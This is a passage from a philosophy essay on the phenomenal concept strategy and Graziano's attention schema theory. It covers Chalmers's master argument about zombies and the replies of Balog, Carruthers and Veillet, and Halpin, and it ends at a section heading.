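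If the believer had said "that stuff", he would have referred to the muslin. Balog in effect takes "this pain" to work like "that stuff", and Frankish takes it to work like "that ectoplasm". Papineau's difficulty with the quotational model gives Frankish some support, because if the general concept of experience that the model requires includes a theory, "this experience" describes the pain as well as presenting it. But a false description need not prevent reference. Someone who points at a whale and says "that fish" is still talking about the whale. Balog and Frankish disagree about whether the belief that pain has a feel could be mistaken, as the belief that whales are fish was, or whether having a feel is what people mean by "pain".

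Frankish also doubts that a thought can refer to a pain just by containing it. Putting iron filings into a representation would not make it represent iron, so a thought that contains a pain must need something more to be about pain. According to Frankish, Balog does not explain what that is.

Frankish says less about where phenomenal concepts get their content, which he admits is a major challenge for illusionists. He suggests that it comes from the role the concepts play, including their links to other concepts, sensory states and emotional reactions. As evidence that the concepts have more structure than Balog allows, he mentions pain asymbolia, a condition in which people recognize their pains but no longer find them unpleasant. This suggests that the ordinary concept of pain has an emotional part, but it does not show that the rest of the concept could exist in a creature that had never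 felt anything. Frankish adds that even if phenomenal concepts turn out to be contradictory, they could still help people keep track of their own sensory states.

### Whether a tracked illusion is real

Attention schema theory, combined with a causal theory of reference, looks like a form of realism, because "awareness" then refers to attention or something close to it. Attention is real and physical, so people who say they are aware of an apple are usually right. They are wrong only when they add that their awareness is not physical. This sounds like the weak illusionism that Balog accepts.

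Frankish would not count it as realism about phenomenal consciousness. He points out that a concept can reliably track something that it radically misrepresents. His example is an ungainly object, designed by Richard Gregory, that from one angle looks exactly like a Penrose triangle, a solid figure that cannot exist in three dimensions. Someone could use the concept of a Penrose triangle to pick out such objects very accurately, even though there are no Penrose triangles. Similarly, Frankish calls a physical property "quasi-phenomenal" if introspection typically misrepresents it as a felt quality. A realist has to show that there is really something felt about the property.

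By this standard, a causal theory of reference does not make Graziano a realist, because nothing in his account of attention as a competition between signals involves a feel. Balog would presumably agree with Frankish here. If nothing about attention amounts to there being something it is like to see red, she would say that the theory is not about experience, whatever "awareness" refers to.

Graziano might answer that when scientists found that colours depend on the mind, they kept the word "colour" and came to think of colours as whatever properties of objects cause our colour sensations. Frankish allows that people could do the same with "phenomenal", but he thinks this would confuse scientific work because dualist intuitions are so closely tied to the word. If that is the only obstacle, much of the difference between a realist and an illusionist version of attention schema theory is in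 vocabulary.

An illusionist's theory of reference limits what they can say. Frankish acknowledges that illusionism fits badly with strong causal theories, on which a representation gets its content from its connection to the thing it refers to. On such a theory, a concept of something that never existed would have no content, and nobody could have an illusion about it. Someone who holds a strong causal theory and accepts Graziano's account therefore has good reason to say that people's claims about experience are false claims about something real.

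### The risk of arguing from reference

Stephen Stich has long warned philosophers against using a theory of reference to settle what exists. Philosophers who do this start from a theory of how words refer, conclude that a certain word does or does not refer to anything, and then infer whether the thing exists. Some have argued in this way that there are no beliefs, because nothing in the brain fits our everyday descriptions of them. Stich objects that they leave the crucial last step undefended. A theory of reference is about words and their users, and it takes a further argument to show whether beliefs exist.

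*Against Arguments from Reference*, by Mallon, Machery, Nichols and Stich, raises a different objection. Philosophers test theories of reference against intuitions about examples, such as Kripke's example about the mathematician Kurt Gödel. Suppose that a man called Schmidt proved the theorem for which Gödel is famous, and that Gödel stole it. If someone who knows only that Gödel is supposed to have proved the theorem uses his name, a descriptive theory implies that she is talking about Schmidt, since he fits the description, while a causal theory implies that she is talking about Gödel. The paper cites experiments which suggest that intuitions about reference vary between cultures, and between individuals in the same culture. It argues that a theory of reference which accommodated this variation could no longer support conclusions about what exists.

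Jonathan Ichikawa and colleagues dispute this in *In Defense of a Kripkean Dogma* (2011). They accept that experiments can test the two theories, but say that these experiments do not help decide between them and that doing so requires different data. Machery, Mallon and colleagues replied that most of the criticisms fail to address their concerns.

The warning applies especially to attention schema theory. Two people who agree about attention, the schema and everything people say about experience could still disagree about whether experience exists, because one holds a causal theory of reference and the other a descriptive one. No experiment on the brain would resolve their disagreement, so it would be a mistake for either of them to present their answer as a discovery about the mind. They would do better to say that attention exists, the ethereal thing does not, and "experience" is ambiguous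 between the two.

Balog's defence of realism also relies partly on an argument about reference. She infers that experiences exist from the claim that phenomenal concepts contain what they refer to, and she objects that illusionism cannot explain how our concepts refer. She could set the theory of concepts aside and rely only on her awareness of her own pain, which she considers more certain than any theory. But an illusionist would say that this certainty is one of the things the schema is meant to explain.

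## Chalmers's dilemma and Graziano's question about causation

Supporters of the phenomenal concept strategy hope to use facts about our concepts to explain the gap between physical and phenomenal knowledge, and then explain those facts physically. Chalmers argues that no account of phenomenal concepts can do both. His "master argument" depends on what a zombie would believe about itself and whether those beliefs would be as good as ours.

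### The master argument

As before, P is the complete physical truth about the world. C is a thesis, put forward by a supporter of the strategy, about what is special in how we think about experience, for instance that our thoughts quote the experiences they are about. E describes our epistemic situation, by which Chalmers means which of our beliefs are true, justified, and substantive rather than trivial. The strategy works only if P explains C and C explains E.

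1. If P & ~C is conceivable, then physical facts do not explain C.
2. If P & ~C is not conceivable, then C does not explain our epistemic situation.
3. Therefore either physical facts do not explain C, or C does not explain our epistemic situation.

The argument for premise 1 repeats the reasoning behind the explanatory gap. If we can conceive of creatures physically just like us who do not think about their states in the special way, then the physical facts do not explain why we do. Chalmers means the kind of explanation in which small-scale facts explain a large-scale one, as facts about molecules explain why water is liquid. He thinks that a person who grasped such an explanation could no longer conceive of the small-scale facts without the large-scale one. Other kinds of explanation need not meet this standard. For example, striking a match explains the flame, although anyone can conceive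 of a struck match that fails to light. Some philosophers reject Chalmers's standard. He replies that they should not have been troubled by the explanatory gap, and so do not need phenomenal concepts to explain it.

If C mentioned experiences, Chalmers could win easily with premise 1, because zombies have no experiences. He therefore lets supporters state C in terms of quasi-phenomenal concepts, which need not refer to any experience, so a zombie might have them too.

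Premise 2 covers the case in which the physical facts guarantee C. A zombie shares all our physical facts, so in this case C is true of the zombie too. But Chalmers holds that a zombie is not in our epistemic situation. If C can be true of a creature that is not in that situation, C does not explain why we are in it.

Chalmers compares a person with her zombie twin by pairing the beliefs they would express in the same words, which need not have the same content. He assumes that zombies have beliefs, and he regards this as a concession. If zombies had no beliefs, they would have no concepts either, and physical facts would not explain how anyone comes to have concepts.

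Chalmers's argument now depends on the claim that zombies do not share our epistemic situation. To support it, he imagines a debate in a zombie world between an eliminativist, who says that zombies are conscious only in the sense that they perform certain functions, and a realist, who says that they are conscious in a further sense. If people held this debate in our world, dualists and type-B physicalists would side with the realist. Chalmers thinks the eliminativist is right in the zombie world. If so, some beliefs that are true when we hold them are false when zombies do.

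Balog disagrees, because she thinks the zombie realist's word "consciousness" refers to a brain state that he really has. Chalmers therefore adds an example about knowledge, in which Mary's zombie twin leaves her own black-and-white room and sees a tomato. Zombie Mary can now sort red things by sight, and she can think "I am in this state now". But seeing red is like nothing for her, so she seems to have nothing further to learn.

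Balog's example of the Yogis, who directly recognize brain states that feel like nothing, suggests that a zombie could recognize its brain states in the same way. Chalmers allows that it might, but says that a Yogi who enters a new state learns at most that this sort of state is this sort of state, which is trivial, whereas Mary learns something substantive.

These examples are less independent than they look. Zombie Mary behaves exactly as Mary does. She exclaims that she never imagined red would look like that, compares it with orange the next day, and remembers it for years. By any behavioral test, she has learned something substantive. Chalmers denies that she has because he thinks such knowledge requires an experience for it to be about. A type-B physicalist will find this hard to reject, having already granted that experience is real and that a zombie would lack it.

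### What an engineer would expect

Chalmers thinks every account of phenomenal concepts is either "thin", meaning that physical facts can explain it but it cannot explain what Mary learns, or "thick", meaning that it can explain what she learns but physical facts cannot explain it. He thinks the quotational account can be either, depending on how one builds it.

In one thought experiment, an engineer designs a system that can embed one of its own neural states, N, in a thought of the form "that state: N". The engineer then replaces N with a different state, M, perhaps made of silicon, that does the same job. Chalmers sees no reason to expect the system to notice. On this thin version of the account, the system can point to whatever state it is in, but it has no access to what that state is like in itself.

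The engineer could instead embed an experience. The resulting thought might well give the system substantive knowledge, and replacing the experience with another should change what the system knows. But this design uses experience as a component, so it cannot help explain experience in physical terms. Chalmers thinks Loar's account is thick in this way, because Loar assumes that experiences present themselves by how they feel. He thinks the indexical account and Hill's account of separate conceptual roles are thin.

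Replacing N with M shows less than Chalmers suggests, because the argument assumes that how a state feels depends on more than its function. A physicalist who thinks it depends only on function will say that M feels just as N did, so the system has missed nothing. But many type-B physicalists can't say this, because they allow that a silicon copy of a person might have no experience.

### Balog accepts the gap

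Balog accepts both conclusions that Chalmers offers as alternatives, but denies that they harm physicalism. She rejects his suggestion to use quasi-phenomenal concepts, and distinguishes two ways of stating C. Stated physically, C might be the claim that some neural states are parts of others, while stated phenomenally, it is the claim that a thought about a current pain contains the pain. Physical facts explain C under the physical statement, and C explains our epistemic situation under the phenomenal one. She thinks both statements describe the same fact.

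For example, a railway timetable explains why the man in the grey coat was at the station at noon, and the thief's presence there at that time explains how a suitcase disappeared. If the man in the grey coat is the thief, the timetable explains the same fact that explains the loss of the suitcase, although neither description of him shows that it is the same fact.

Chalmers anticipated this kind of reply. A physicalist who accepts a new gap, between physical facts and phenomenal concepts, needs a reason to think that such gaps are harmless. If she has a good one, she could have used it to dismiss the original gap without mentioning phenomenal concepts, and if she doesn't, she now has two gaps to explain.

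Balog answers that her account supplies the reason, because it shows how both gaps would arise in a purely physical world. She admits to assuming that such a world, with phenomenal concepts in it, is conceivable. But she says that Chalmers also assumes his own principle when he infers a gap in reality from a gap in explanation. She calls the result a stalemate, which philosophers can break only by asking which view of the world is simpler and explains more overall. Mabaquiao (2015), in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy and a Master Argument*, finds her defence successful and agrees about the stalemate.

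A stalemate is enough for Balog, who aims to show that the arguments against physicalism do not force anyone to give it up, but the strategy seemed to promise more. On her account, we know what pain is like partly because there is something it is like to have a thought with a pain in it, and no physical description of the thought conveys this. So someone who doubts physicalism because of the gap will find the same gap in her explanation. Chalmers considers her kind of reply the most reasonable one open to a type-B physicalist, and denies only that it gives anyone a reason to accept type-B physicalism.

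### Whether a zombie knows as much as we do

Carruthers and Veillet defend the strategy more ambitiously, by arguing that zombies share our epistemic situation. They first consider the objection that Chalmers uses "phenomenal concept" in two senses, a first-person sense in which zombies lack such concepts and a third-person sense in which they have them, but find that his argument still needs an answer when restated without the ambiguity. Malatesti, in *Thinking about Phenomenal Concepts*, thinks the objection is unfair because Chalmers explicitly asks for a version of C that uses no phenomenal concepts.

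Carruthers and Veillet's answer relies on Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes is a substance called XYZ instead of H2O. When Oscar on Earth says "water is refreshing", he is talking about H2O. His twin uses the same words to talk about XYZ. Both are right, and neither knows more than the other. Carruthers and Veillet say the same about Mary and Zombie Mary. Mary learns about her phenomenal states, and Zombie Mary learns just as much about her "schmenomenal" states, which play the same part in her mind but feel like nothing. The zombie realist is also right, because he is talking about schmenomenal consciousness, which zombies have.

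Chalmers objects that people imagine zombies differently, as creatures whose inner lives are far poorer than ours and contain nothing comparable to experience for them to know about. Carruthers and Veillet reply that a zombie's life is poorer because it has no feelings, but that its knowledge is no poorer than ours.

Carruthers and Veillet support this with an argument about a zombie's zombie. Zombie Chalmers has concepts that are isolated from his physical concepts, so he can think of a physical duplicate of himself that lacks *this*. He finds such a duplicate conceivable, thinks that Mary would learn something, and believes in an explanatory gap. He might complain that the phenomenal concept strategy leaves out the most important thing about him. His experiences can't explain these thoughts, because he has none, but his isolated concepts can. Since Chalmers reasons in the same way, they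 conclude that isolated concepts explain Chalmers's reasoning too.

Chalmers could say that Zombie Chalmers's concepts refer to nothing, like the water concept of someone on a planet without water who only seems to see lakes. Carruthers and Veillet doubt this, since a concept that a creature applies whenever it is in a certain perceptual state presumably refers to that state. But they think their argument would survive even if the zombie's concepts were empty. A child may behave well because he believes that Santa rewards good children, so his concept of Santa helps to explain what he does even though Santa doesn't exist. A zombie's isolated concept could explain his reasoning in the same way.

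This is a good explanation of why people reason as they do about consciousness. But Chalmers can accept most of it, because he already grants that a zombie's beliefs about its inner states would be as isolated from its physical beliefs as ours are. He says the arguments against physicalism start from what Mary *knows*. An explanation of why she would believe she had learned something, whether or not she had, is more useful to a type-A physicalist.

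Carruthers and Veillet therefore need their claim that Zombie Mary knows as much as Mary. The claim is consistent but odd. If Zombie Mary can learn just as much without feeling anything, then the feel of red determines what Mary's knowledge is about without making her better informed. Water plays the same role for Oscar, who would have known just as much if he had lived among lakes of XYZ. But the feel of red seemed to be what Mary came to grasp when she left her room.

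Papineau gives a similar answer about a silicon zombie, a copy of a person with chips in place of neurons. The example suits type-B physicalists, who think that a complete physical duplicate without experience is impossible but usually leave open whether a silicon copy would have experience. According to Chalmers, Papineau holds that the copy's thoughts about its own states would refer, and count as knowledge, much as ours do. In *Leaving the Dream Behind*, Murillo-Lara (2023) reports that Papineau calls such states "schmonscious", and objects that a supporter must first give an independent reason to believe in them.

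Chalmers suspects that, on Papineau's view, Mary's new knowledge is only a way of pointing at her own state, which a silicon copy could also do. He argues that she actually learns more than that. Suppose Mary wonders which brain state she is in. A colleague who knows all the physical facts cannot share her ignorance, because those facts include which state she is in. But if he has never seen colours, he may still not know what it is like for Mary to see a tomato. So when Mary learned what it is like to see red, she learned more than which state she was in. Papineau's later account, on which a sensory template collects information about an experience, gives Mary more than a pointer. But a silicon copy could collect the same information, so this account does not show what Mary knows that the copy doesn't.

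### Two attempts to undo the dilemma

Malatesti answers Chalmers with a dilemma of his own. If Chalmers does not grant that phenomenal concepts block the zombie argument, he doesn't need the master argument. If he does grant it, C must describe whatever features of our psychology let us conceive that a physical duplicate differs from us. Nobody can then imagine a zombie of whom C is true, because someone who attributes her own physical state to the zombie, and her own perspective on that state, has no ground left for thinking that it differs from her. Similarly, Malatesti argues, a person can't think that somebody else sees an object differently from her while attributing her own view of the object to him.

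The comparison explains well why a type-B physicalist should find it hard to hold the whole case in mind. But Chalmers's refusal to grant that phenomenal concepts block the zombie argument does not make the master argument unnecessary, because he offers the master argument as a reason for that refusal. Malatesti also admits that the idea of a physical property being "given" to someone in a certain way is almost empty as it stands. Chalmers would ask for the details and then ask whether physical facts explain them.

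Murillo-Lara has a different explanation of why zombies do not share our epistemic situation. He points out that many of a zombie's beliefs about experience are true, such as the belief that it is not in pain. Zombies are wrong only when they attribute experiences to themselves. Murillo-Lara argues that when such a belief is true, an experience justifies it, much as seeing a tree justifies the belief that a tree is there. The belief is essentially tied to its causal history, which includes that experience. Zombies have no experiences, so they cannot have beliefs of this kind, and they therefore differ from us psychologically as well as in what they feel.

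Murillo-Lara concludes that a physicalist can require a creature to share our psychology as well as our physical make-up before C is true of it. C would then be false of zombies, so it could still explain our epistemic situation even though zombies do not share it. But if we can conceive of a zombie with our physical make-up and without our psychology, then we can conceive of P without C. By premise 1 of the master argument, physical facts then do not explain C. Murillo-Lara replies, following Andreas Elpidorou, that the strategy was meant only to show that the gap between physical and phenomenal truths is compatible with physicalism, not to derive phenomenal truths from physical ones. This is close to Balog's reply, so Murillo-Lara's objection to premise 2 helps physicalists only if Balog is right that they can accept a gap between P and C.

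### The same dilemma for the attention schema

Suppose now that C is the thesis that the brain models its own attention in a simplified way, combines this model with models of the self and of objects, and bases its claims about experience on the result. Physical facts can explain C, at least if they can explain how neural activity comes to carry information about something, and Carruthers and Veillet also have to assume that they can. A physical duplicate of Bob would have an attention schema just as surely as it would have a body schema, so P without C is not conceivable.

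Bob's zombie twin therefore also has the schema. Chalmers would say that the schema cannot explain Bob's epistemic situation, because Bob is right to say he has experience and his twin is wrong. Under attention schema theory, Graziano can reply that there is no such difference, since Bob and his twin have the same attention and the same schema. The zombies also debate consciousness, and whichever side wins their debate wins ours too. When Mary and Zombie Mary see their tomatoes, both gain the same new colour information and draw the same conclusions from it.

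Anyone who gives this reply must accept that our belief in experience is no truer than a zombie's, whatever "experience" refers to. A person with a toothache cannot say that she has evidence of her own experience that her zombie twin lacks. Chalmers thinks Mary's belief that she is having a colour experience is almost completely certain, and that Zombie Mary's belief is much less justified, if it is justified at all. According to attention schema theory, the two are equally certain for the same reason, so their certainty is not evidence of anything that only one of them has.

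Carruthers and Veillet accept part of this consequence, since they also think that zombies know their own states as well as we know ours. They avoid the rest by holding that our beliefs, unlike the zombies', are about feelings. Graziano cannot appeal to this difference unless he adds that attention feels like something in us but not in zombies, and his theory would not explain why.

Chalmers exempts theories like attention schema theory from his master argument. He was writing in 2006, five years before Graziano proposed the theory, but it fits his description of a type-A strategy that uses psychology to explain why people believe in a gap that does not exist. The master argument assumes that zombies are conceivable. Type-B physicalists typically grant this, so Chalmers can argue that the zombies they conceive of would not share our epistemic situation. Type-A physicalists deny that zombies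 are conceivable on reflection, so the argument does not apply to them, though Chalmers has other objections to their view. The exemption would not cover a type-B version of attention schema theory, on which Mary learns a truth about experience that Zombie Mary does not. A defender of that version would have to explain why Mary and Zombie Mary differ in this way when both have the same schema.

### How a feeling could cause a report

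Graziano challenges anyone who thinks that the brain produces a feeling. He calls the familiar problem of how neurons could do this "Arrow A", and the problem of how the feeling then affects the neurons "Arrow B". Bob says that he has an experience because his brain contains the information that he has one. If the feeling is the source of this information, it must excite some neurons and inhibit others in exactly the pattern that represents the information.

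Light affects the brain through the rods and cones of the eye. Graziano says that a feeling would need receptors too, and nobody has found any. Neurons would have to detect the feeling itself, not just the electric fields, oscillations or integrated information that supposedly give rise to it. Without Arrow B, Bob might have a magnificent experience of the apple, but it would not be why he says he has one or why he describes it as he does. Graziano notes that Daniel Dennett asked much the same question, "And then what happens?", about theories of consciousness.

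Dualists have the most trouble with this question, and the zombie argument shows why. Chalmers's zombie twin says "I am conscious" without having any feelings, so the physical events in his brain are enough to make him say it. The same events happen in Chalmers's brain. Balog cites arguments by Barry Loewer and Papineau that leave an opponent of physicalism three options:

- Feelings have no physical effects, in which case they play no part in Bob's report.
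- His report has two sufficient causes, one physical and one not, in which case he would have made it without the feeling.
- Some physical events do not have sufficient physical causes, in which case neurons should sometimes fire when nothing physical makes them.

Some dualists say that we are acquainted with our experiences, and that this relation is as basic as experience itself. Acquaintance might explain how Bob *knows* about his experience without the experience affecting him. But Bob also talks about it, which requires nerves to move his tongue. Acquaintance explains his speech only if it affects those nerves, and dualists would still have to explain how it does.

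A type-B physicalist can answer that the feeling is a physical state and so causes whatever that state causes. If pain is the firing of C-fibres, then it is not something extra that the C-fibres produce, and nothing has to carry information from the pain back to the neurons. Similarly, heat is the motion of molecules, so when moving molecules push on the mercury in a thermometer and make it expand, heat is making it expand, and the thermometer needs no second device to detect the heat.

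Graziano's demand for receptors that respond to the feeling, rather than to its physical basis, assumes that these are two different things. Arrow B is therefore a reason to identify them, not an objection to doing so, because the alternatives make it hard to see how people could talk about their experiences. Balog lists mental causation among the considerations that might break her stalemate with Chalmers.

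Identifying a feeling with a neural state explains why the feeling has effects, but not why people describe it as non-physical. Suppose that Bob's experience of red is a neural state and that this state causes him to say that his experience is not physical. The identity does not explain why he says this, and if anything makes it more surprising. A type-B physicalist still needs an account of how Bob represents the state, which might involve phenomenal concepts or a simplified model.

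A further difficulty arises if Chalmers's engineer replaces the neural state that is Bob's experience with a silicon part that does the same job. Bob still makes the same reports. If the silicon part feels like nothing, as many type-B physicalists allow, then Bob's feeling caused his earlier reports, but he would have made them without it. Similarly, when smoke sets off an alarm that also responds to steam, someone who hears it from the next room cannot tell which of the two set it off.

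A type-B physicalist can avoid this result by identifying the feeling with the job rather than with the neural state that does it. Bob would then have the feeling with the silicon part too, and his reports would again be a reliable sign of experience. But she could no longer say that a silicon copy that works exactly as Bob does might feel nothing.

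## Whether the attention schema could be a phenomenal concept

A type-B physicalist can explain why Bob thinks of his experience as non-physical by appealing to either phenomenal concepts or the attention schema. If the schema is a phenomenal concept, these are the same explanation.

Graziano does not call the schema a concept. In his survey of possible solutions to the meta-problem, Chalmers puts attention schema theory under introspective models and discusses phenomenal concepts under a separate heading. Nobody seems to have argued in print that the attention schema and phenomenal concepts are the same thing, so the case for and against has to be based on the mechanism each theory proposes.

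### What a phenomenal concept has to do

A concept has to be something a person can think with. Someone who has the concept of pain can use it when nothing hurts, to hope that a tooth won't ache tomorrow or to infer that a limping dog is suffering. Graziano uses the word "think" only for when higher cognition accesses information and works with it. If the brain has only built an automatic model of something, he says the person "intuits" it. The attention schema is such a model, and only some of its information reaches higher cognition. Graziano guesses that most mammals and birds have a schema much like ours, though they may be unable to reflect on it. If he is right, a crow could have an attention schema without any concept of awareness.

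The schema doesn't seem to have the right form for reasoning either. A map can show a bridge, but nobody can use the map's symbols to say that there will be a bridge if the council funds it. Similarly, the schema can depict Bob's attention on the apple, and perhaps a rival's attention too, but Bob needs concepts to wonder whether his rival would have noticed the apple in worse light.

A phenomenal concept must also be isolated from physical concepts, in the sense that no one could reason from a physical description to the conclusion that the concept applies. The schema is hard to influence, since reading neuroscience does not change it, but this does not show that it is isolated in that sense. Knowing that the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equal does not change how they look either, and people do not conclude that length is mysterious.

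According to Graziano, the schema depicts awareness as something that enables a person to react to a thing and remember it. A concept that inherited this content would have a one-way link to behaviour. If Bob is aware of the apple, it would follow that he can reach for it, but he could reach for it without being aware of it, since something else might have moved his arm. Zombies would therefore remain conceivable, which is all that Balog requires. Carruthers and Veillet would reject the concept, because they allow no conceptual links of this kind. Their stricter standard requires that people can also conceive of the reverse of a zombie, a creature whose experiences have no effect on anything it does, and a concept taken from the schema would rule that creature out. All this assumes that the schema depicts awareness as a thing that *has* these powers. If it depicts awareness as *whatever*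 has them, a scientist who found the mechanism behind Bob's reactions would have found his awareness, and zombies would be inconceivable too.

Even complete isolation may explain too little. Chalmers points out that our concepts of belief also seem independent of our physical concepts, yet hardly anyone is puzzled by introspecting the belief that Canberra is in Australia. He has a similar objection to explanations that rely on what introspection leaves out, and he counts Graziano's among them. The philosopher David Armstrong compared introspection to an illusion in which a woman seems headless because a sheet covers her head. Chalmers replies that we often don't see people's heads, for instance when somebody is in the way, without taking them to be headless.

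Thoughts are a difficult case for attention schema theory because, on Graziano's account, the schema depicts attention to a thought in much the same way as attention to an apple. If the schema alone explained why consciousness seems non-physical, thinking that 2 + 2 = 4 should seem as mysterious as seeing red. Graziano can reply that the schema does not depict beliefs that a person isn't attending to. But this reply doesn't cover the thoughts people do attend to, and Chalmers observes that fewer people claim a special experience of thinking than of seeing or feeling.

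Supporters of the phenomenal concept strategy usually say that a phenomenal concept refers to an experience without describing it. The attention schema fails this requirement because it is a description of attention. On a causal theory of reference, it may still refer to attention, however inaccurate the description is. But a concept of what it is like to see red should refer to R, the state Mary enters when she sees a tomato, and not to attention, a process that also occurs when she listens to a bird.

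The schema can register some differences between experiences, such as whether a noise caught Bob's attention or he was listening for it, but it cannot distinguish red from green without the visual model that the brain binds to it. The combination looks much like Papineau's old formula, "the experience: —". The schema would supply the words before the colon, and the visual model would fill the blank. In Papineau's formula, though, an experience fills the blank, whereas the visual model is a description of an apple. The model can fill the blank only if experiencing red consists in having this description active in the right way. Carruthers holds a view of this kind, but Graziano says only that a brain that draws on both models will think and claim that it has the experience.

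The schema also fails the remaining requirement, that a person acquires the concept by having the experience, because Mary had a schema before she saw red. Graziano does claim that without the schema we would not know what subjective experience is. If so, a person needs the schema to form any phenomenal concept, but it does not give her the concept of any particular experience.

### Model, concept and explanation

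These results count heavily against the proposal that the schema *is* a phenomenal concept. A defender could widen the proposal to include the models of the self and of objects, noting that Papineau already builds phenomenal concepts out of sensory templates. Together, these models would distinguish red from green, and Mary would acquire part of the set by looking at a tomato. They still would not let her think about an experience she is neither having nor imagining, which is why Papineau gave her a separate non-sensory file.

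The proposal would also force supporters of the phenomenal concept strategy to give up the claim that a phenomenal concept contains nothing that might turn out to be false. If the misleading description is part of the concept, people misdescribe their experiences every time they think of them as experiences. The concept might still refer, either to attention or to the colour state that attention has strengthened.

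More plausibly, cognition forms the concept *from* the schema. Graziano comes close to saying so in his reply to Dennett, who suggested that people need an attention schema and dogs do not. Graziano answers that dogs probably lack people's beliefs and myths about the mind, but that these elaborate a deeper model that many animals share. He also thinks that information is lost at each step from attention to schema to thought to speech.

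Two accounts of phenomenal concepts need a general concept of experience, and the attention schema, an innate model of attention, is a good candidate for its source. Papineau could find no acceptable source for the concept, which the quotational model required, and Carruthers also relies on such a concept in *Reducing the Phenomenal*. The attention schema represents something inside a person that takes hold of an object. That is enough to turn her thought from the object to her own state, even though the schema leaves out neurons. Carruthers and Graziano also roughly agree on what there is for the concept to refer to. Carruthers identifies experience with perceptual content that the brain broadcasts, and Graziano includes such broadcasting in what he means by attention.

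On this proposal, the concept can refer to a state that the model misdescribes. When Mary thinks "this experience", she refers to a real state of her brain, and her belief that the state is non-physical comes from the model that helped direct her thought to it. She can give up the belief and keep the concept, as people kept the concept of a whale when they stopped believing that whales were fish. The proposal is again weakest on isolation. Papineau rejected everyday psychology as the source of the general concept because it would make "this pain has no effects" a contradiction, and a concept formed from the schema might do the same. Physicalists can perhaps accept this, since they believe that pains have effects and their account requires only that zombies be conceivable. They would then have to explain why the claim that pains have no effects sounds false to most people but not contradictory.

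The phenomenal concept strategy needs a physical explanation of quasi-phenomenal concepts, the kind that even a zombie might have, and attention schema theory might also supply it. Chalmers thinks that the usual accounts of these concepts explain too little even for an illusionist, who only has to explain why people find experience puzzling. Some further feature of the concepts would have to explain that. Chalmers does not suggest that the attention schema is this feature, but it fits, because it would explain why a physical brain attributes something peculiar to itself.

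Chalmers thinks a complete solution to the meta-problem should explain why creatures with our intuitions came to exist. Graziano's answer is that the attention schema, as a model of attention, helps the brain control it. Particular qualities would need a separate explanation, and Chalmers sees promise in an analogy with colour. The visual system has little information about the physical properties of surfaces, so it marks which objects are alike by representing them as having simple qualities, such as redness, that don't correspond to anything in physics. Introspection might attribute simple qualities to experiences for a similar reason. Graziano describes colour as a compressed spectrum, which fits this idea well.

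Illusionists could stop there, because they hold that the model misleads and that the concepts that rest on it need not refer to anything with felt qualities. Type-B physicalists have to add that the concepts refer to real experiences and that people *know* what those experiences are like. Chalmers considers how they might support these claims with a causal theory of reference and a theory of knowledge on which a true belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it. But simple theories of this kind would apply equally to a zombie, so they would not explain why Mary knows something that Zombie Mary does not. The schema helps to explain why people believe in a gap, which both type-B physicalists and illusionists need to explain.

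### Awareness and chance

Halpin (2026), in *Constructivism for Consciousness*, offers another way to hold that Bob's claims about his awareness are true. He accepts Graziano's theory for the sake of argument and asks what would make it true that Bob is aware of the apple. He takes his answer from David Lewis's account of laws and chances in physics.

Lewis thought that the world consists, at bottom, of particular events, and that laws of nature are not something further that makes those events happen. A very short summary of everything that ever occurs would leave out nearly all of it, and a full list would be too long to be useful. Lewis's "best system" is the summary that best balances simplicity and informativeness, and a law is a generalization that follows from it.

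Chances are harder to fit in. Suppose that a radon atom has a one-half chance of decaying within four days. The proportion of atoms that actually decay in that time could be higher or lower by luck, so the chance is not the same thing as the proportion. But a system that includes chances can summarize the statistics of decay far more efficiently than one that doesn't. For Lewis, the statement that the chance is one half is true because the best system implies it, and nothing extra in the atom has to correspond to it.

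Later philosophers extended the idea beyond physics. Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender argue that ecology can have its own best system, stated in its own vocabulary. Halpin uses the word "constructs" for notions justified by their role in such a system, and suggests free energy in chemistry and adaptation in biology as examples. He applies the idea to the everyday psychology that people use to understand themselves and each other. On his view, a person is aware of an apple if and only if the best systematization of that psychology implies that she is. Dennett had similarly said that to believe something is to be a creature whose behaviour others can best predict by attributing the belief to it.

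Halpin draws on Graziano's theory because the schema is already a compact summary of a large amount of data about attention. In humans, on Halpin's reading, a "cognitive/linguistic interface" translates the schema into claims such as "I see the red apple but my competitor does not." These claims are a first draft of the best system, and Halpin assumes that they are normally right in simple cases. He also requires that the point of view from which people make these claims be indispensable, not just convenient. He thinks it is, because a creature that could not keep track of its own attention could not resist any distraction. His account thus resembles the proposal that cognition forms its concept of awareness from the schema, but it adds a theory of truth.

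Halpin next argues that this concept is a concept of phenomenal consciousness. It is subjective because every claim of awareness has a subject, which the model of the self supplies, and because other people cannot learn what is in Bob's schema until he speaks or writes. It is phenomenal, he says, because it has the five features philosophers usually look for. The interface can produce "I imagine a red apple" or "I am hallucinating a red apple" as easily as "I see one", so its claims concern how things appear. Awareness is unified because attention combines information from several senses into a model of one object, and the model of attention inherits this unity. It is ineffable because the schema contains far more than the interface can put into words.

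Halpin argues that awareness is intrinsic, meaning that it does not depend on anything outside the person. He imagines a universe that contains a single electron. The best summary of such a simple universe would hardly need to mention charge, but we still say that the electron is negatively charged because we apply our own physics to it. He applies the same reasoning to Donald Davidson's thought experiment about Swampman, a creature who comes into existence by accident, alone in his universe and with no past. If Swampman's brain contains a schema that we would translate as "I am aware of a red apple", we attribute an experience of red to him.

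The fifth mark, irreducibility, matters most to Halpin. Levine objected that any proposed link between a brain state and a feeling looks arbitrary, and Halpin replies that he proposes no such link. Just as physicists do not identify the chance of decay with an arrangement of atoms, he does not identify awareness with the schema or with any other structure, function or mechanism. He treats claims about awareness as part of an interpretation that people lay over the physical facts.

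Halpin therefore holds that zombies are conceivable, but only as a way of looking at ordinary people. The zombie argument needs two possible creatures, Bob and a physical duplicate who lacks something Bob has. Halpin says there is only Bob, whom one can describe with or without the psychology of awareness. Someone who imagines a zombie is refusing to apply that psychology, much as someone might describe our universe as a sequence of events without mentioning laws or chances.

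An illusionist thinks Bob's claim to have phenomenal experience is useful but false. Halpin thinks its usefulness, suitably idealized, is part of what makes it true. An identity theorist agrees that the claim is true, but only because "experience" refers to a state of Bob's brain. Halpin's account doesn't require such a state. It is still physicalist because the physical facts determine which system is best.

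His view also suggests a way to separate what is true in the schema's description from what is misleading. A claim about awareness is true if the best personal psychology requires it. People could hardly understand each other without saying who has noticed what, so claims of that kind would be true. The claim that noticing has no physical substance would not be, since people can manage without it.

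### Whether the construct leaves experience out

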